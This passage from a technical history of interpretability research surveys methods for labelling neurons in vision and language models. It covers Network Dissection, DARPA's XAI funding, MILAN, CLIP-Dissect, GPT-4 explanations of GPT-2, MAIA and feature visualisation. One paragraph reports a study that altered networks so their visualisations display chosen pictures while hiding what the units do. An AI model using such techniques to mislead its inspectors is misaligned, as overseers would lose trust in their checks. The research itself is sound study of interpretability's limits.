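Removing a single concept is more difficult. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) looked for the neurons in Stable Diffusion 1.4 that respond to each of 40 concepts. Some pairs of concepts from different categories shared as many as 71 percent of their neurons. Zeroing the neurons for one concept could therefore damage the other, so the study recommends adjusting their weights instead. Other researchers now train sparse autoencoders to find directions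 in diffusion models instead of using single neurons.

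## What did government funding pay for?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, partly funded GAN Dissection. DARPA's Explainable AI programme aimed to help people who rely on an AI system understand it and judge when to trust it. The MIT group behind Network Dissection had already developed its method when it joined the programme, and most of what it later produced was more useful to researchers than to the users DARPA wanted to help.

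### What DARPA asked for

DARPA began planning the programme in 2015 and called for proposals in August 2016. Its manager, Gunning, told prospective applicants that the explanations were for end users who depend on a system's decisions (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, 2016). These users should learn why the system made a decision, when it tends to fail and perhaps how to correct it. Each team had to build an explainable model and an interface to present its explanations. A team could expect about $800,000 to $2 million a year.

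Gunning and Aha report in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that work started in May 2017 with eleven development teams. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. The programme ended in 2021, according to XAITK, the website for its software toolkit.

One of DARPA's three strategies, "deep explanation", was to modify deep networks so that they learned more explainable features or generated explanations. Gunning and Aha mention that techniques for linking concepts to parts of a network already existed when DARPA drew up the plan. So earlier work of this kind probably helped to shape the programme, which in turn influenced later work.

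However, DARPA judged explanations by how well they helped people. Gunning and Aha write that this was necessary, although an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient. The teams therefore had to run experiments on users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance on a task and whether they trusted the system when they should. Network Dissection is an automatic measure that counts labelled units, and a network could have hundreds of these detectors without helping an intelligence analyst.

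### The MIT group's place in the programme

The MIT group was part of a team with Georgia Tech and the University of Texas at Austin, led by the research company Raytheon BBN Technologies. Their project, EQUAS (Explainable Question Answering System), dealt with visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image, such as "How many dogs are there?"

The plan was to match neurons to concepts and turn the neurons' activations into sentences. Gunning and Aha give the example "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars", and cite the 2014 study of scene networks as the basis for the matching. The system would also highlight important parts of the image, show similar cases from the training data and explain why it had rejected other answers.

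*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a progress report from that November, has a slide on Network Dissection. It also shows an "audit trail", a drawing of the most strongly activated path through the network to a particular output unit.

The journal version of Network Dissection came closest to the promised bicycle sentence. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the units of a ResNet to recognise actions such as fishing. Its score for an action is

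$$s = \sum_n w_n x_n,$$

where $x_n$ is the sum of unit $n$'s activation map and $w_n$ is the weight the classifier gives that unit for the action. They ranked the units by $w_n x_n$ and listed the labels of the highest. For one fishing picture, these were "person", "tree", "river" and "water". The list can also help to explain a mistake. The classifier took one picture of gardening for "cutting vegetables", partly because a table unit was responding to the ground.

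The ranking is exact for this classifier, because the score is the sum of the units' contributions. The labels are weaker, because a unit can get one even if it overlaps only slightly with the concept. Zhou and colleagues also gave only examples and didn't test whether the lists help anyone predict what the classifier will do, which is what DARPA wanted to know.

### Who paid for which paper

The acknowledgements show when DARPA's money arrived. For the later work, Bau's doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), lists partners that both funded the research and collaborated on it. In the table, NSF stands for the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research outside medicine.

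| Work | US military funding | NSF | Other support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study of scene networks, 2014 | Office of Naval Research | Yes | MIT Big Data Initiative, Google, Xerox, NVIDIA |
| Network Dissection, 2017 | Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship | Yes | MIT Big Data Initiative, Toyota, Google, Amazon, Facebook, NVIDIA |
| Network Dissection, journal version | DARPA, Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship | Yes | Same as for the 2017 paper |
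| GAN Dissection, 2018 | DARPA | Yes | MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, NVIDIA |
| *Understanding the Role of Individual Units*, 2020 | DARPA | Yes | MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, NVIDIA, public funders in Spain and Hong Kong |
| Bau's thesis, 2021 | DARPA (two programmes) | Not listed | MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, Adobe, Facebook, Philips Signify |

The Vannevar Bush fellowship is a Defense Department award, paid in this case through the Office of Naval Research, so military money supported this work from the start. DARPA's money came later, after Bau and colleagues had presented Network Dissection at a conference in July 2017. The "18" in the DARPA contract number, FA8750-18-C-0004, stands for the fiscal year that began that October.

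DARPA can therefore take some credit for the larger set of experiments in the journal version, for GAN Dissection and for the 2020 study, but not for the idea of labelling units, the overlap score or the first rotation test. The acknowledgements don't divide the work between funders, so it is hard to say how much credit DARPA deserves. At the rates Gunning announced, a team would have received about $2.8 million to $7 million over three and a half years, but four institutions shared whatever EQUAS received.

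The same NSF grant, "Advancing Visual Recognition with Feature Visualizations", supported all four papers from the 2017 conference paper to the 2020 study. Its title describes them better than "question answering" does. GAN Dissection in particular has little to do with answering questions about pictures, so the group seems to have had considerable freedom to follow its own interests. Since NSF and IBM also paid for this research, much of it might well have happened without DARPA, though perhaps more slowly.

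### What EQUAS learned from its users

*Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021) is the team's own retrospective. The team began with static explanations, such as sentences, lists of named features and heat maps over the image. These helped people estimate how good the system was overall, but only slightly helped them predict whether it would get a particular question right.

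In one experiment, the team studied a question-answering system's record and wrote a few rules describing when it succeeded or failed. For example, it was almost always right if the answer was a sport or an animal, and almost always wrong if it had to read letters or numbers. People then saw an image and a question and guessed whether the system would answer correctly. Those given the rules guessed right 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 61.4 percent for those without them. The difference was statistically significant, with about 200 people in each group, but 2.5 points is a small gain from being given a summary of the system's strengths and weaknesses. The rules came from the system's answers, so the experiment doesn't test explanations based on units.

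A second experiment had a larger effect. To teach people to tell similar birds apart, the researchers started with a picture of each of two species. They searched for a small region in each picture such that pasting the second region into the first picture would push the classifier towards the second species. These regions showed learners where to look. Learners reached 78.8 percent accuracy on new pictures, compared with 74.3 percent for people shown heat maps and 71.1 percent for people shown no explanation. The result is useful, but people learned about birds and may have understood the classifier no better than before.

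Because static explanations did so little, Ferguson and colleagues began to let people edit them. If an explanation lists the features a system relies on, a user could cross one out to make the system stop relying on it.

They tried this on a detector that had to learn a new class, such as a new type of aircraft, from a single picture. Users saw five features and chose one for the detector to count most strongly as evidence against the class. Their choices helped 38 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random choices. But the wrong choices did so much damage that the average gain in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was only 0.006. In a later version, users themselves painted the distinguishing parts of the aircraft, such as a wing tip. That work was unfinished when the programme ended.

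When DARPA's managers summed up the programme, they included a detector of this kind that used network dissection to find the most important features. This is probably Ferguson and colleagues' project, although they don't mention Network Dissection by name. If so, this is the closest the programme came to testing dissected units on ordinary users, and the benefit was close to zero. The labels could still be right, since people may be bad at guessing which features will mislead a detector.

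### From finding units to changing rules

The MIT contribution that Ferguson and colleagues do describe is a method for editing an image generator, which Bau and others published in 2020. It treats the weights of one layer, $W$, as a memory that links input patterns, called keys, to output patterns, called values. To change one link, a user picks examples of where the change should apply, which give a key $k^*$, and an example of what should appear there, which gives a value $v^*$. In the simplest case, the new weights are

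$$W' = W + (v^* - Wk^*)\frac{d^T}{d^T k^*}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k^*$ makes the fraction equal 1, so the layer outputs exactly $v^*$, the new output for that key. The method chooses the direction $d$ so that the layer's outputs for other keys change as little as possible.

With this method, a user can make a generator draw trees growing out of the top of every tower, without training it on new pictures. In a comparison on faces, people judged 90.2 percent of the edits more realistic than those of the previous leading method. One edit changed children's faces but not adults', which suggests that the generator stores separate rules for the two.

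This suited DARPA's aims better than a list of labelled units, because it lets people correct a model. Gunning's plan had listed correcting errors as "extra credit" in the evaluation. But a key is a direction, meaning a pattern over all of a layer's units, and the method doesn't need any single unit to stand for a tower. By the end of the programme, the group that had done most to promote single units was also working with directions.

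### What DARPA counted as success

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, 10,800 of them without supervision, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Turek, who succeeded Gunning as manager, gives the main findings in the presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need help. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, and the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse. Letting users give the system advice increased their trust significantly more than explanations alone did.

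The first of these findings is weak evidence of success, because people may like an explanation that doesn't help them. Higher trust is good only if the system is reliable, which is why DARPA had asked for "appropriate" trust.

DARPA's managers also counted it as a success that explanation could improve accuracy. They had initially assumed that the most accurate models are the hardest to explain. Turek's example is Guided Zoom, which checks whether a classifier's evidence for its answer resembles the evidence it used in training. It raised accuracy in identifying bird species from 82.3 to 85.0 percent, with smaller gains on dogs and aircraft. The rotation test had already given a reason to doubt the assumption in 2017, since it removed labels without reducing accuracy.

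DARPA had asked the psychology team for a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work, but this proved too ambitious, and the team produced descriptive models instead. The managers also dropped their plan to test all teams on a common set of problems, because they thought it more valuable to explore a wide range of problems. That may have been sensible, but it makes dissection harder to compare with the other teams' methods. The managers concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone and that researchers still needed better ways to measure whether an explanation works.

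### Public money for critics and successors

Governments also paid for research that questioned the focus on single units. The European Research Council, a European Union funding body, supported the critique by Gale and colleagues and Net2Vec, the 2018 method that compares single units with combinations of them.

In the United States, public support has continued, but now for research on large language models. NSF announced a $9 million grant for the National Deep Inference Fabric, which Bau now leads at Northeastern University. Large language models often have more than 100 billion parameters, and few universities have the computers to study their internal workings. The project hosts large open models and lets researchers run experiments on them remotely, including ones that change a model's internal computations as it runs. Switching off units in a generator was the same general type of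 experiment, but researchers can use the new platform without assuming that single units are the right thing to study.

HigherGov's award record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, shows that NSF had committed about $6.2 million by August 2025, up from $1.6 million at the start. The grant runs from May 2024 to April 2028, about as long as DARPA's whole programme lasted.

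## How did labels grow from a word list to written descriptions?

Network Dissection can only name concepts in Broden, and to add one, someone has to find images that contain it and mark the pixels by hand. From 2020 on, researchers extended the labels, first by combining words on the list and then by having other models write descriptions. This greatly widened the range of possible labels but made them harder to check, because nobody has marked the image regions that a sentence describes.

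### Combining words with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the labelled images and the IoU score but allowed a label to be a logical formula. Their search starts with the single concepts that best match a unit. It then repeatedly extends the ten best formulas with further concepts, using AND, OR or NOT, and keeps the ten results with the highest IoU, until the formulas reach a chosen length.

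One unit in the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer ResNet trained on scenes got the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Here is how the search could arrive at that label, using invented numbers. Suppose the unit's mask covers 10,000 pixels, and water covers 30,000, of which 3,000 are inside the mask. The IoU for "water" is 3,000/37,000, or 0.08. Including rivers adds 5,000 pixels, 1,500 of them inside the mask, which raises the IoU to 4,500/40,500, or 0.11. If 20,000 of these 35,000 pixels are blue but only 500 of the blue ones are inside the mask, excluding blue leaves 15,000 pixels, 4,000 of them inside, and the IoU rises to 4,000/21,000, or 0.19.

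Across all 512 units in the layer, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. In unit 106, for example, the best single word was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula reached 0.17 by adding tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds while excluding football fields, so "bullring" was much too narrow.

Some of this gain would probably appear even for a unit that matched no particular concept. Allowing longer formulas gives the search more ways to fit the same images, and it can still choose a shorter one if that fits better. Scoring the formulas on images not used in the search would show how much of the gain is real.

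Mu and Andreas also read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69 percent had learned a meaningful combination, while the others responded to at least some unrelated things. For 28 of the 88 meaningful units, the words in the formula had no obvious connection. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" seems to describe a detector of vertical rails. A person can work this out from the formula and the pictures, but the search can't, because formulas can only use concepts labelled in the images and Broden doesn't label vertical rails.

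The formulas also helped the researchers fool the network. The layer they studied feeds directly into the output, so the weight between a unit and a class shows how strongly the unit supports that class. The unit for water that isn't blue supports "swimming hole". Making the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole changed the network's answer to "grotto". Another unit supports "clean room" but also responds to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room".

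The igloo example is better evidence for a label than the blue water example, because only the network with the igloo unit mistook the corridor for a clean room. Several other networks made the same mistake about the blue water, which suggests that many networks pick up a bias from the training photographs. Both are selected examples, and we don't know how often such a prediction would fail.

### Sentences learned from human descriptions

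Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the formula with a phrase in ordinary English. Their method, MILAN, represents a unit by the 15 images that activate it most, with the most active regions marked. It then looks for the description $d$ that has the highest pointwise mutual information with this set of regions, $E$:

$$\text{pmi}(d; E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d).$$

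Here $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability that a person would describe these regions as $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use $d$ for any unit. Subtracting the second term penalises descriptions that fit almost everything. Suppose people would describe a set of regions as "animals" with probability 0.05 and as "grass near animals" with probability 0.04. An ordinary captioning model would choose "animals". But if people use "animals" for 5 percent of all units and "grass near animals" for only 0.1 percent, then "animals" scores $\log 1 = 0$ and "grass near animals" scores $\log 40 \approx 3.7$, so the more specific description is chosen. In practice, MILAN multiplies the second term by 0.2, because the full penalty discourages common words such as "the" and makes the phrases ungrammatical.

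Both probabilities come from models that learned from human descriptions. Hernandez and colleagues showed the top regions of about 20,000 units, from seven image classifiers, generators and other vision networks, to three people each. This gave them 60,000 descriptions. They then tested MILAN on networks that they had left out of its training, and measured agreement with the human descriptions using BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two phrases:

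| Network | Logical formulas | Network Dissection | Captioning alone | MILAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet, Places | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The formulas probably aren't as bad as their BERTScores make them look. BERTScore compares them with phrases that people wrote, and a string of nouns joined by OR doesn't resemble such a phrase even when it is accurate. MILAN had learned to imitate the style of the human descriptions used to score it. The comparison with captioning is fairer, and in that comparison mutual information adds between 0.01 and 0.08 to the score.

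MILAN made several kinds of mistakes. People had linked one unit to yellow and green animals, food and instruments, but MILAN described it as "noodle dishes". It gave a unit for sea life the vague label "similar color patterns". For a unit that was active on the crowd at sports events, it described the athletes instead.

A more practical test used pictures from ten ImageNet classes. Half of the training pictures had the name of the correct class written in a corner, while every test picture had a random name. This lowered a network's accuracy from 69.9 to 58.8 percent. MILAN described 300 of the 1,024 units examined with words such as "text" or "letter". Removing 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 points, whereas removing units by the same procedure without regard to their descriptions raised it by less than one point. The 4.9 points are a best case, because Hernandez and colleagues used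 the test pictures to decide when to stop removing units; when they did not, the gain was 3.1 points. This is still good evidence that many of the "text" labels were right.

MILAN found 142 face units in networks trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces, compared with 213 in networks trained on ordinary ImageNet. Blurring the faces therefore doesn't stop a network from learning to respond to them.

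### Labels from an image-text model

MILAN doesn't need a list of concepts, but it does need thousands of human descriptions, which limits its use on other kinds of image, as *CoSy* (2024) points out. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids both. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on a very large number of images with accompanying text. CLIP turns each image and each text into a list of numbers, and training makes the two lists similar if the image and text belong together.

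CLIP-Dissect has three steps. It first computes how well every probe image matches every word in a vocabulary, usually the 20,000 most common English words. If $I_i$ is CLIP's list for image $i$ and $T_j$ its list for word $j$, the match is

$$P_{i,j} = I_i \cdot T_j.$$

The method then runs the network on the same images and records the unit's mean activation on each. It labels the unit with the word whose match scores across the images are most similar to these activations. The probe images need no labels, so any collection of images can be used.

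The accuracy of the labels depends heavily on how the last step measures similarity. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on the output units of a ResNet trained on ImageNet, whose correct labels are the names of their classes. With the 1,000 class names as the vocabulary, cosine similarity between matches and activations found the right name for only 15.9 percent of the units. They suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. Their preferred measure uses only the 100 images that activate the unit most. Much like MILAN, it gives a higher score to a word that fits these images but not the top images of other units. This measure found the right name for 95.0 percent of the units.

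The method is also fast. It labelled all the units in five layers of a ResNet in under four minutes. For the same task, MILAN took 56 minutes, Network Dissection more than four hours, and the search for logical formulas well over 14 hours.

The 95 percent accuracy doesn't apply to hidden units, because they have no correct name to check a label against. When Oikarinen and Weng rated the labels of 500 random units, they found a good match for 65.5 percent on average. CLIP-Dissect averages over the activation map, so it loses track of where in an image a unit is active, which makes simple patterns harder to identify. It also depends on what CLIP learned in training, so it may do poorly on images such as astronomical ones. Its labels still come from a list, in this case of 20,000 words, although anyone can extend the list by typing in more.

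Later methods wrote longer descriptions and, like CLIP-Dissect, needed no labelled data. Bai and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* that people chose the new method's description of a unit as the best more than twice as often as they chose the best earlier method's.

### Language models that describe language models

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to text. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, they used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. Cammarata, who had the idea of asking GPT-4 for explanations, had earlier studied curve detectors in image networks with Chris Olah, whom the team thanks for discussions about the project's direction.

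*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, describes how Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2. They ran GPT-2 on 50,000 pieces of text and gave GPT-4 the texts that activated a neuron most, along with the neuron's activation at each word or part of a word. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4 received only this explanation and some new text, and predicted how active the neuron would be at each point. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

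This change mattered because a description now had to help predict a unit's activation on a new image. "Similar color patterns" may be true of a unit, but it would hardly help with that prediction.

A stricter score replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 is running. Write $m(x)$ for GPT-2's normal output on text $x$, $m_s(x)$ for its output with the predicted activations, and $m_\mu(x)$ for its output if the neuron always has its average activation. If $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, the score is

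$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[D(m_s(x), m(x))]}{\mathbb{E}_x[D(m_\mu(x), m(x))]}.$$

The score is 1 if replacing a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones leaves GPT-2's output unchanged, and 0 if this does no better than replacing them with the neuron's average activation. Computing the score takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation between predicted and real activations, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

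Most of the explanations did badly. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons weren't very interesting. By a looser standard, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* counts 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent, whose explanation captured more than half of the variation in their activation. Scores were lower in later layers and much lower for larger models. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote, so the poor results were partly due to GPT-4.

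Scoring by prediction soon returned to vision. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to predict a unit's activations from its label. Labels from Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect all scored poorly. The paper's own method scored more than three times as high by describing a unit with several concepts instead of one. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced a similar test for models that handle both images and text.

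A test of this kind can still be too easy when one model both writes and tests the explanations, because it may understand its own vague wording better than a person would. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) used the language model Gemma both to explain vision features from captions of image patches and to predict the activations. Bills and colleagues worried about a similar problem and confirmed that people also preferred the high-scoring explanations. Relying on captions adds another limit, since an explanation can't include an important detail that the caption leaves out, such as the angle of an edge.

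### An agent that runs experiments

All of these methods describe a fixed set of examples. If a unit's top images all show a dog in a bow tie, a researcher can't tell from them whether the unit responds to the dog, the tie or both. To find out, the researcher would look for a picture of a child in a bow tie, or make one.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, a system that automates the experiments used to label a unit. MAIA gives GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, tools that it uses by writing short programs. These tools can find the 15 images that activate a unit most, generate new images from a text prompt, edit existing images and measure the unit's response to each. MAIA usually starts with the top images and proposes a description, then tests it on new images and revises it until it produces a final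 label.

To compare MAIA with MILAN and with human experts who used the same tools, the researchers had GPT-4 write 14 image prompts for each label, seven that should activate the unit and seven that shouldn't. They pooled the 42 prompts from the three labels, and another copy of GPT-4 chose the seven that best fitted each label and the seven that fitted it worst. An image generator drew the pictures, and the researchers measured the unit's activations. Pooling the prompts penalises incomplete labels. If a unit responds to trains and dogs but its label is only "trains", a prompt about dogs might be among the worst fits and still activate the unit strongly. This works only if another label mentions dogs.

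In all three vision networks tested, MAIA's labels predicted activations better than MILAN's and were often about as good as the experts'. MAIA was also tested on 85 artificial units, built from an object detector so that the correct labels were known. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to a concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Judges who saw the correct label preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's 73 percent of the time and to the expert's 53 percent of the time. Artificial units are probably easier to label than real ones, because they respond only to simple things that the detector recognises.

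MAIA's labels also helped in choosing which units a classifier should use. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a network on four breeds of dog, each usually shown against a particular background, and then changed the backgrounds in the test pictures. From 50 informative units, MAIA picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A simple classifier that used only these units reached 83.7 percent accuracy, compared with 73.1 percent for the original network and 75.7 percent for one that used 22 units chosen by a standard statistical method.

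But the system needed supervision. It tended to seek to confirm its first guess and to draw conclusions from a few images. Its tools also failed at times, for example when it asked for an image of a flagpole without a flag. Better models should reduce these problems, and switching to a newer image generator already improved the labels.

Running so many experiments is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used MAIA to describe 100 units from the last convolutional layer of a 50-layer ResNet, at a cost of about $65. About ten of the units needed a second attempt because the first gave no description. At that rate, describing all 2,048 units in the layer would cost about $1,300, whereas CLIP-Dissect labels them in a few minutes on one graphics processor.

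*LINE* (2026) also has a language model revise its explanations of vision units over several rounds. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) extends this approach to neurons in the visual system of monkeys. Since nobody can show a monkey millions of pictures, the experiments use a "digital twin", a computer model that predicts the neuron's response. This eases the limit that Quian Quiroga and colleagues faced, with only 90 pictures per session, as long as the twin predicts correctly for pictures the animal never saw.

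### Switching on a feature over a blank image

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, March 2026) presents a way to describe a feature without any example images. The paper studies models that combine a vision network with a language model that can describe what the vision network receives. Its features are directions learned by a sparse autoencoder rather than single units, but the same procedure would work for a unit, since a unit is also a direction.

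They give the model a plain white image. Partway through the vision network, they add the feature's direction $d_i$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the activations $h$ at every position:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d_i.$$

They then ask the language model to describe the image. Because the image is blank, the description should come from the feature. Random directions of the same length gave much worse descriptions, which supports this.

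To score a description, they generated images from it and checked whether these activated the feature. The table shows how often a generated image activated the feature more than a random photograph did (chance would be 50 percent), along with the average activation. Heat maps on the top images showed where the feature was active.

| Source of the description | Gemma 3, beats random photo | Gemma 3, activation | InternVL3, beats random photo | InternVL3, activation |
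| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature switched on over a blank image | 67.5% | 0.324 | 65.5% | 0.141 |
| Top five images | 79.1% | 0.364 | 77.5% | 0.183 |
| Feature switched on over the top five images | 83.8% | 0.505 | 83.3% | 0.252 |

The blank image is clearly worse than the top images on this test, and combining the two is best. One reason may be that the blank-image method shows what the language model reports when a feature is active everywhere at once, which never happens with a real image. That report may not match what activates the feature.

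The main advantage of the blank-image method is that it isn't misled by things that happen to appear together. One feature responds to thin, tangled branches, but its top images all contain birds, so the top-image method described it as "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Among the 300 InternVL3 features on which the two methods' overlap scores differed most, the top-image method described an animal for 125 features that the blank-image method had attributed to the background. These are extreme cases, so the error must be rarer in general. The combined method had the best scores overall but made the same error for 117 features. Hiding the inactive parts of the top images reduced the number to 19.

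The descriptions from blank images also improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters. Ferrando and colleagues expect better models to improve them further.

### How accurate are written labels?

By 2025, there was enough work on written descriptions for language models to fill a survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025). But a sentence can be wrong in more ways than a word from a list, and fluent wording makes the mistakes harder to notice.

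The choice of probe images alone can change a label. In CLIP-Dissect's test on output units, the network, the units and the 1,000 possible names stayed the same, but the method found the right name for 95.0 percent of the units with ImageNet pictures, 70.5 percent with Broden and 46.2 percent with CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. Even with CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds, it named 46 of 118 dog breeds correctly. For a hidden unit, however, nobody knows the right name, and a label from unsuitable pictures looks just as plausible as a good one.

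Small changes to the images can probably alter a label too, since the attacks on the ski resort classifier activated a bed unit where there was no bed. If someone changed the probe images this way, any method that relies on the images that activate a unit most would describe the wrong thing.

Many tests of labels are also too easy to pass. The 2025 comparison by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng showed that an overly broad label passes any test based only on the unit's top images. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) writes a description from up to five top samples and checks it on other samples that activate the feature and on random ones. This is better, but if a feature responds only to cats and dogs, the label "animals" would still do well unless the random samples included enough other animals, such as horses and birds, to reveal the error.

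Even a perfect prediction of a unit's activations does not show what the unit does in the network. Atkinson and Feucht stress this about both MAIA and the work on GPT-2. Bills and colleagues' stricter score tests a neuron's effect on the output, but they mostly relied on the correlation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could help the network capitalise the next word or count sentences, and a description based on activations would be the same in both cases.

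Using a better model to write the descriptions can fix many of these problems. Such a model is less likely to mistake instruments for noodles, can suggest the horses and birds that would test the label "animals", and should make fewer of MAIA's mistakes in planning experiments. But it can't make a short description accurate if a unit responds to several unrelated things, or if the unit behaves differently at low and high activations. The best possible label is then a long list, like some of the formulas from 2020.

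In one layer of GPT-2, Bills and colleagues kept GPT-4 as the explainer but replaced the neurons with directions that they adjusted to be easier to explain. The average score, measured on a mix of top and random texts, rose from 0.147 for neurons to 0.718 for these directions. The comparison favours the directions, because they were chosen for their high scores, and a direction that is easy to explain might not be one that GPT-2 uses. But GPT-4 explained both, so the low scores for neurons can't be due only to its limits.

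## What did research on features and circuits take from this line?

A label describes what a unit responds to, but not how the network computes that response. From 2017 on, Chris Olah and colleagues, first at Google and then at OpenAI, tried to explain that computation, mostly in articles for the online journal Distill. They cited the dissection results and relied on one of them, but most of their methods came from elsewhere. Bau and colleagues went from switching off units in image generators to editing facts in a language model. The influence is much easier to establish in their case, because the image-generator work and the language-model work share an author and an equation.

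### Making an image for each unit

Feature visualisation generates its own images, so it doesn't need the large labelled collection that Network Dissection uses. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start with random noise and calculate how changing each pixel would affect a unit's activation. They change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, then repeat the process 2,560 times.

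Without further constraints, the result is a mess of fine patterns that activate the unit strongly but look like nothing in a photograph. Olah and colleagues therefore shift the image by a few pixels, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and rescale it by up to 5 percent at random before each step. If $\tau$ is such a random change and $a_k$ is the activation of unit $k$, they are looking for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[a_k(\tau(x))\right].$$

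A pattern that works only at one exact position no longer helps much. Researchers also adjust the image as a sum of waves instead of pixel by pixel, scaling the waves so that fine patterns don't dominate.

The method's main advantage over top images is that everything in the generated picture is there because it raised the activation, whereas a photograph also contains things that merely occur alongside the cause. But a single generated picture can still mislead. For one unit in a middle layer of GoogLeNet, the method produced something like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When Olah and colleagues generated several pictures that differed from one another, some had no eyes, but all had a furry texture. Real images that activated the unit were consistent with this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

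*Feature Visualization* appeared in November 2017, four months after Bau and colleagues presented Network Dissection, and used its rotation test. The paper asks whether units are easier to interpret than other directions, and cites both Szegedy and colleagues and Bau and colleagues. In its authors' experience, random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do. This is the clearest documented influence of dissection on the early Distill work, since dissection gave them a published reason to start with units. They already doubted that units were always the right thing to study, because one unit they examined responded to cats, foxes and cars.

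The method has a separate origin. *Feature Visualization* credits the core idea to a 2009 paper by Erhan and colleagues, which predates the studies of object detectors. In Google's announcement of a later article, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) trace their research to the 2015 experiments that became DeepDream, a program known for its psychedelic pictures.

### Pictures instead of words

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) pair each unit with one of these pictures, so that a reader can look up what is active at any position in an image. They object that reducing a unit to a word, as Network Dissection does, loses information. For example, GoogLeNet has several units for floppy ears, which seem to prefer different lengths, degrees of droopiness and surroundings. The same objection applies to the 37 ResNet units all labelled "airplane".

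To estimate how much a unit contributes to an answer, they multiply its activation by the rate at which the answer's score $s$ rises with that activation:

$$\text{contribution}_k = a_k \frac{\partial s}{\partial a_k}.$$

The action classifier that Zhou and colleagues built on dissected units computes its score as a weighted sum, so this gives exactly the $w_n x_n$ they used to rank labels. In a deeper network it's only an approximation, because the rate changes as the activations change.

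The article cites both Network Dissection and Net2Vec, but its interfaces don't use their labels or scores. It also sets a looser standard for detectors than Gale and colleagues later did, arguing that it can be useful to think of a unit as a detector even if it isn't a flawless one. This standard is reasonable for exploring a network, but it makes the claim "this unit detects ears" hard to refute.

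Olah and colleagues used GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, because its units seemed unusually meaningful, though they didn't know why. It became the main network studied in the circuits research, so the results of that research may be better than those from a typical network.

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues challenged the use of optimised pictures to explain units. They altered networks so that a unit's picture showed whatever they chose, while the unit behaved as before on ordinary images. This works because optimised pictures are so unlike photographs that a hidden mechanism can tell them apart. They also found that unaltered networks process the two very differently in most layers, and proved that without strong assumptions about the network, a picture of what activates a unit most can't guarantee anything about the unit's behaviour on other inputs.

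The altered networks show that someone could hide a unit's function, but not that ordinary training does so. The second finding is more worrying for everyday use. The obvious response is to use the pictures only alongside other evidence, as the circuits researchers had already done in their most careful work.

### Features, circuits and universality

In March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed three claims about neural networks:

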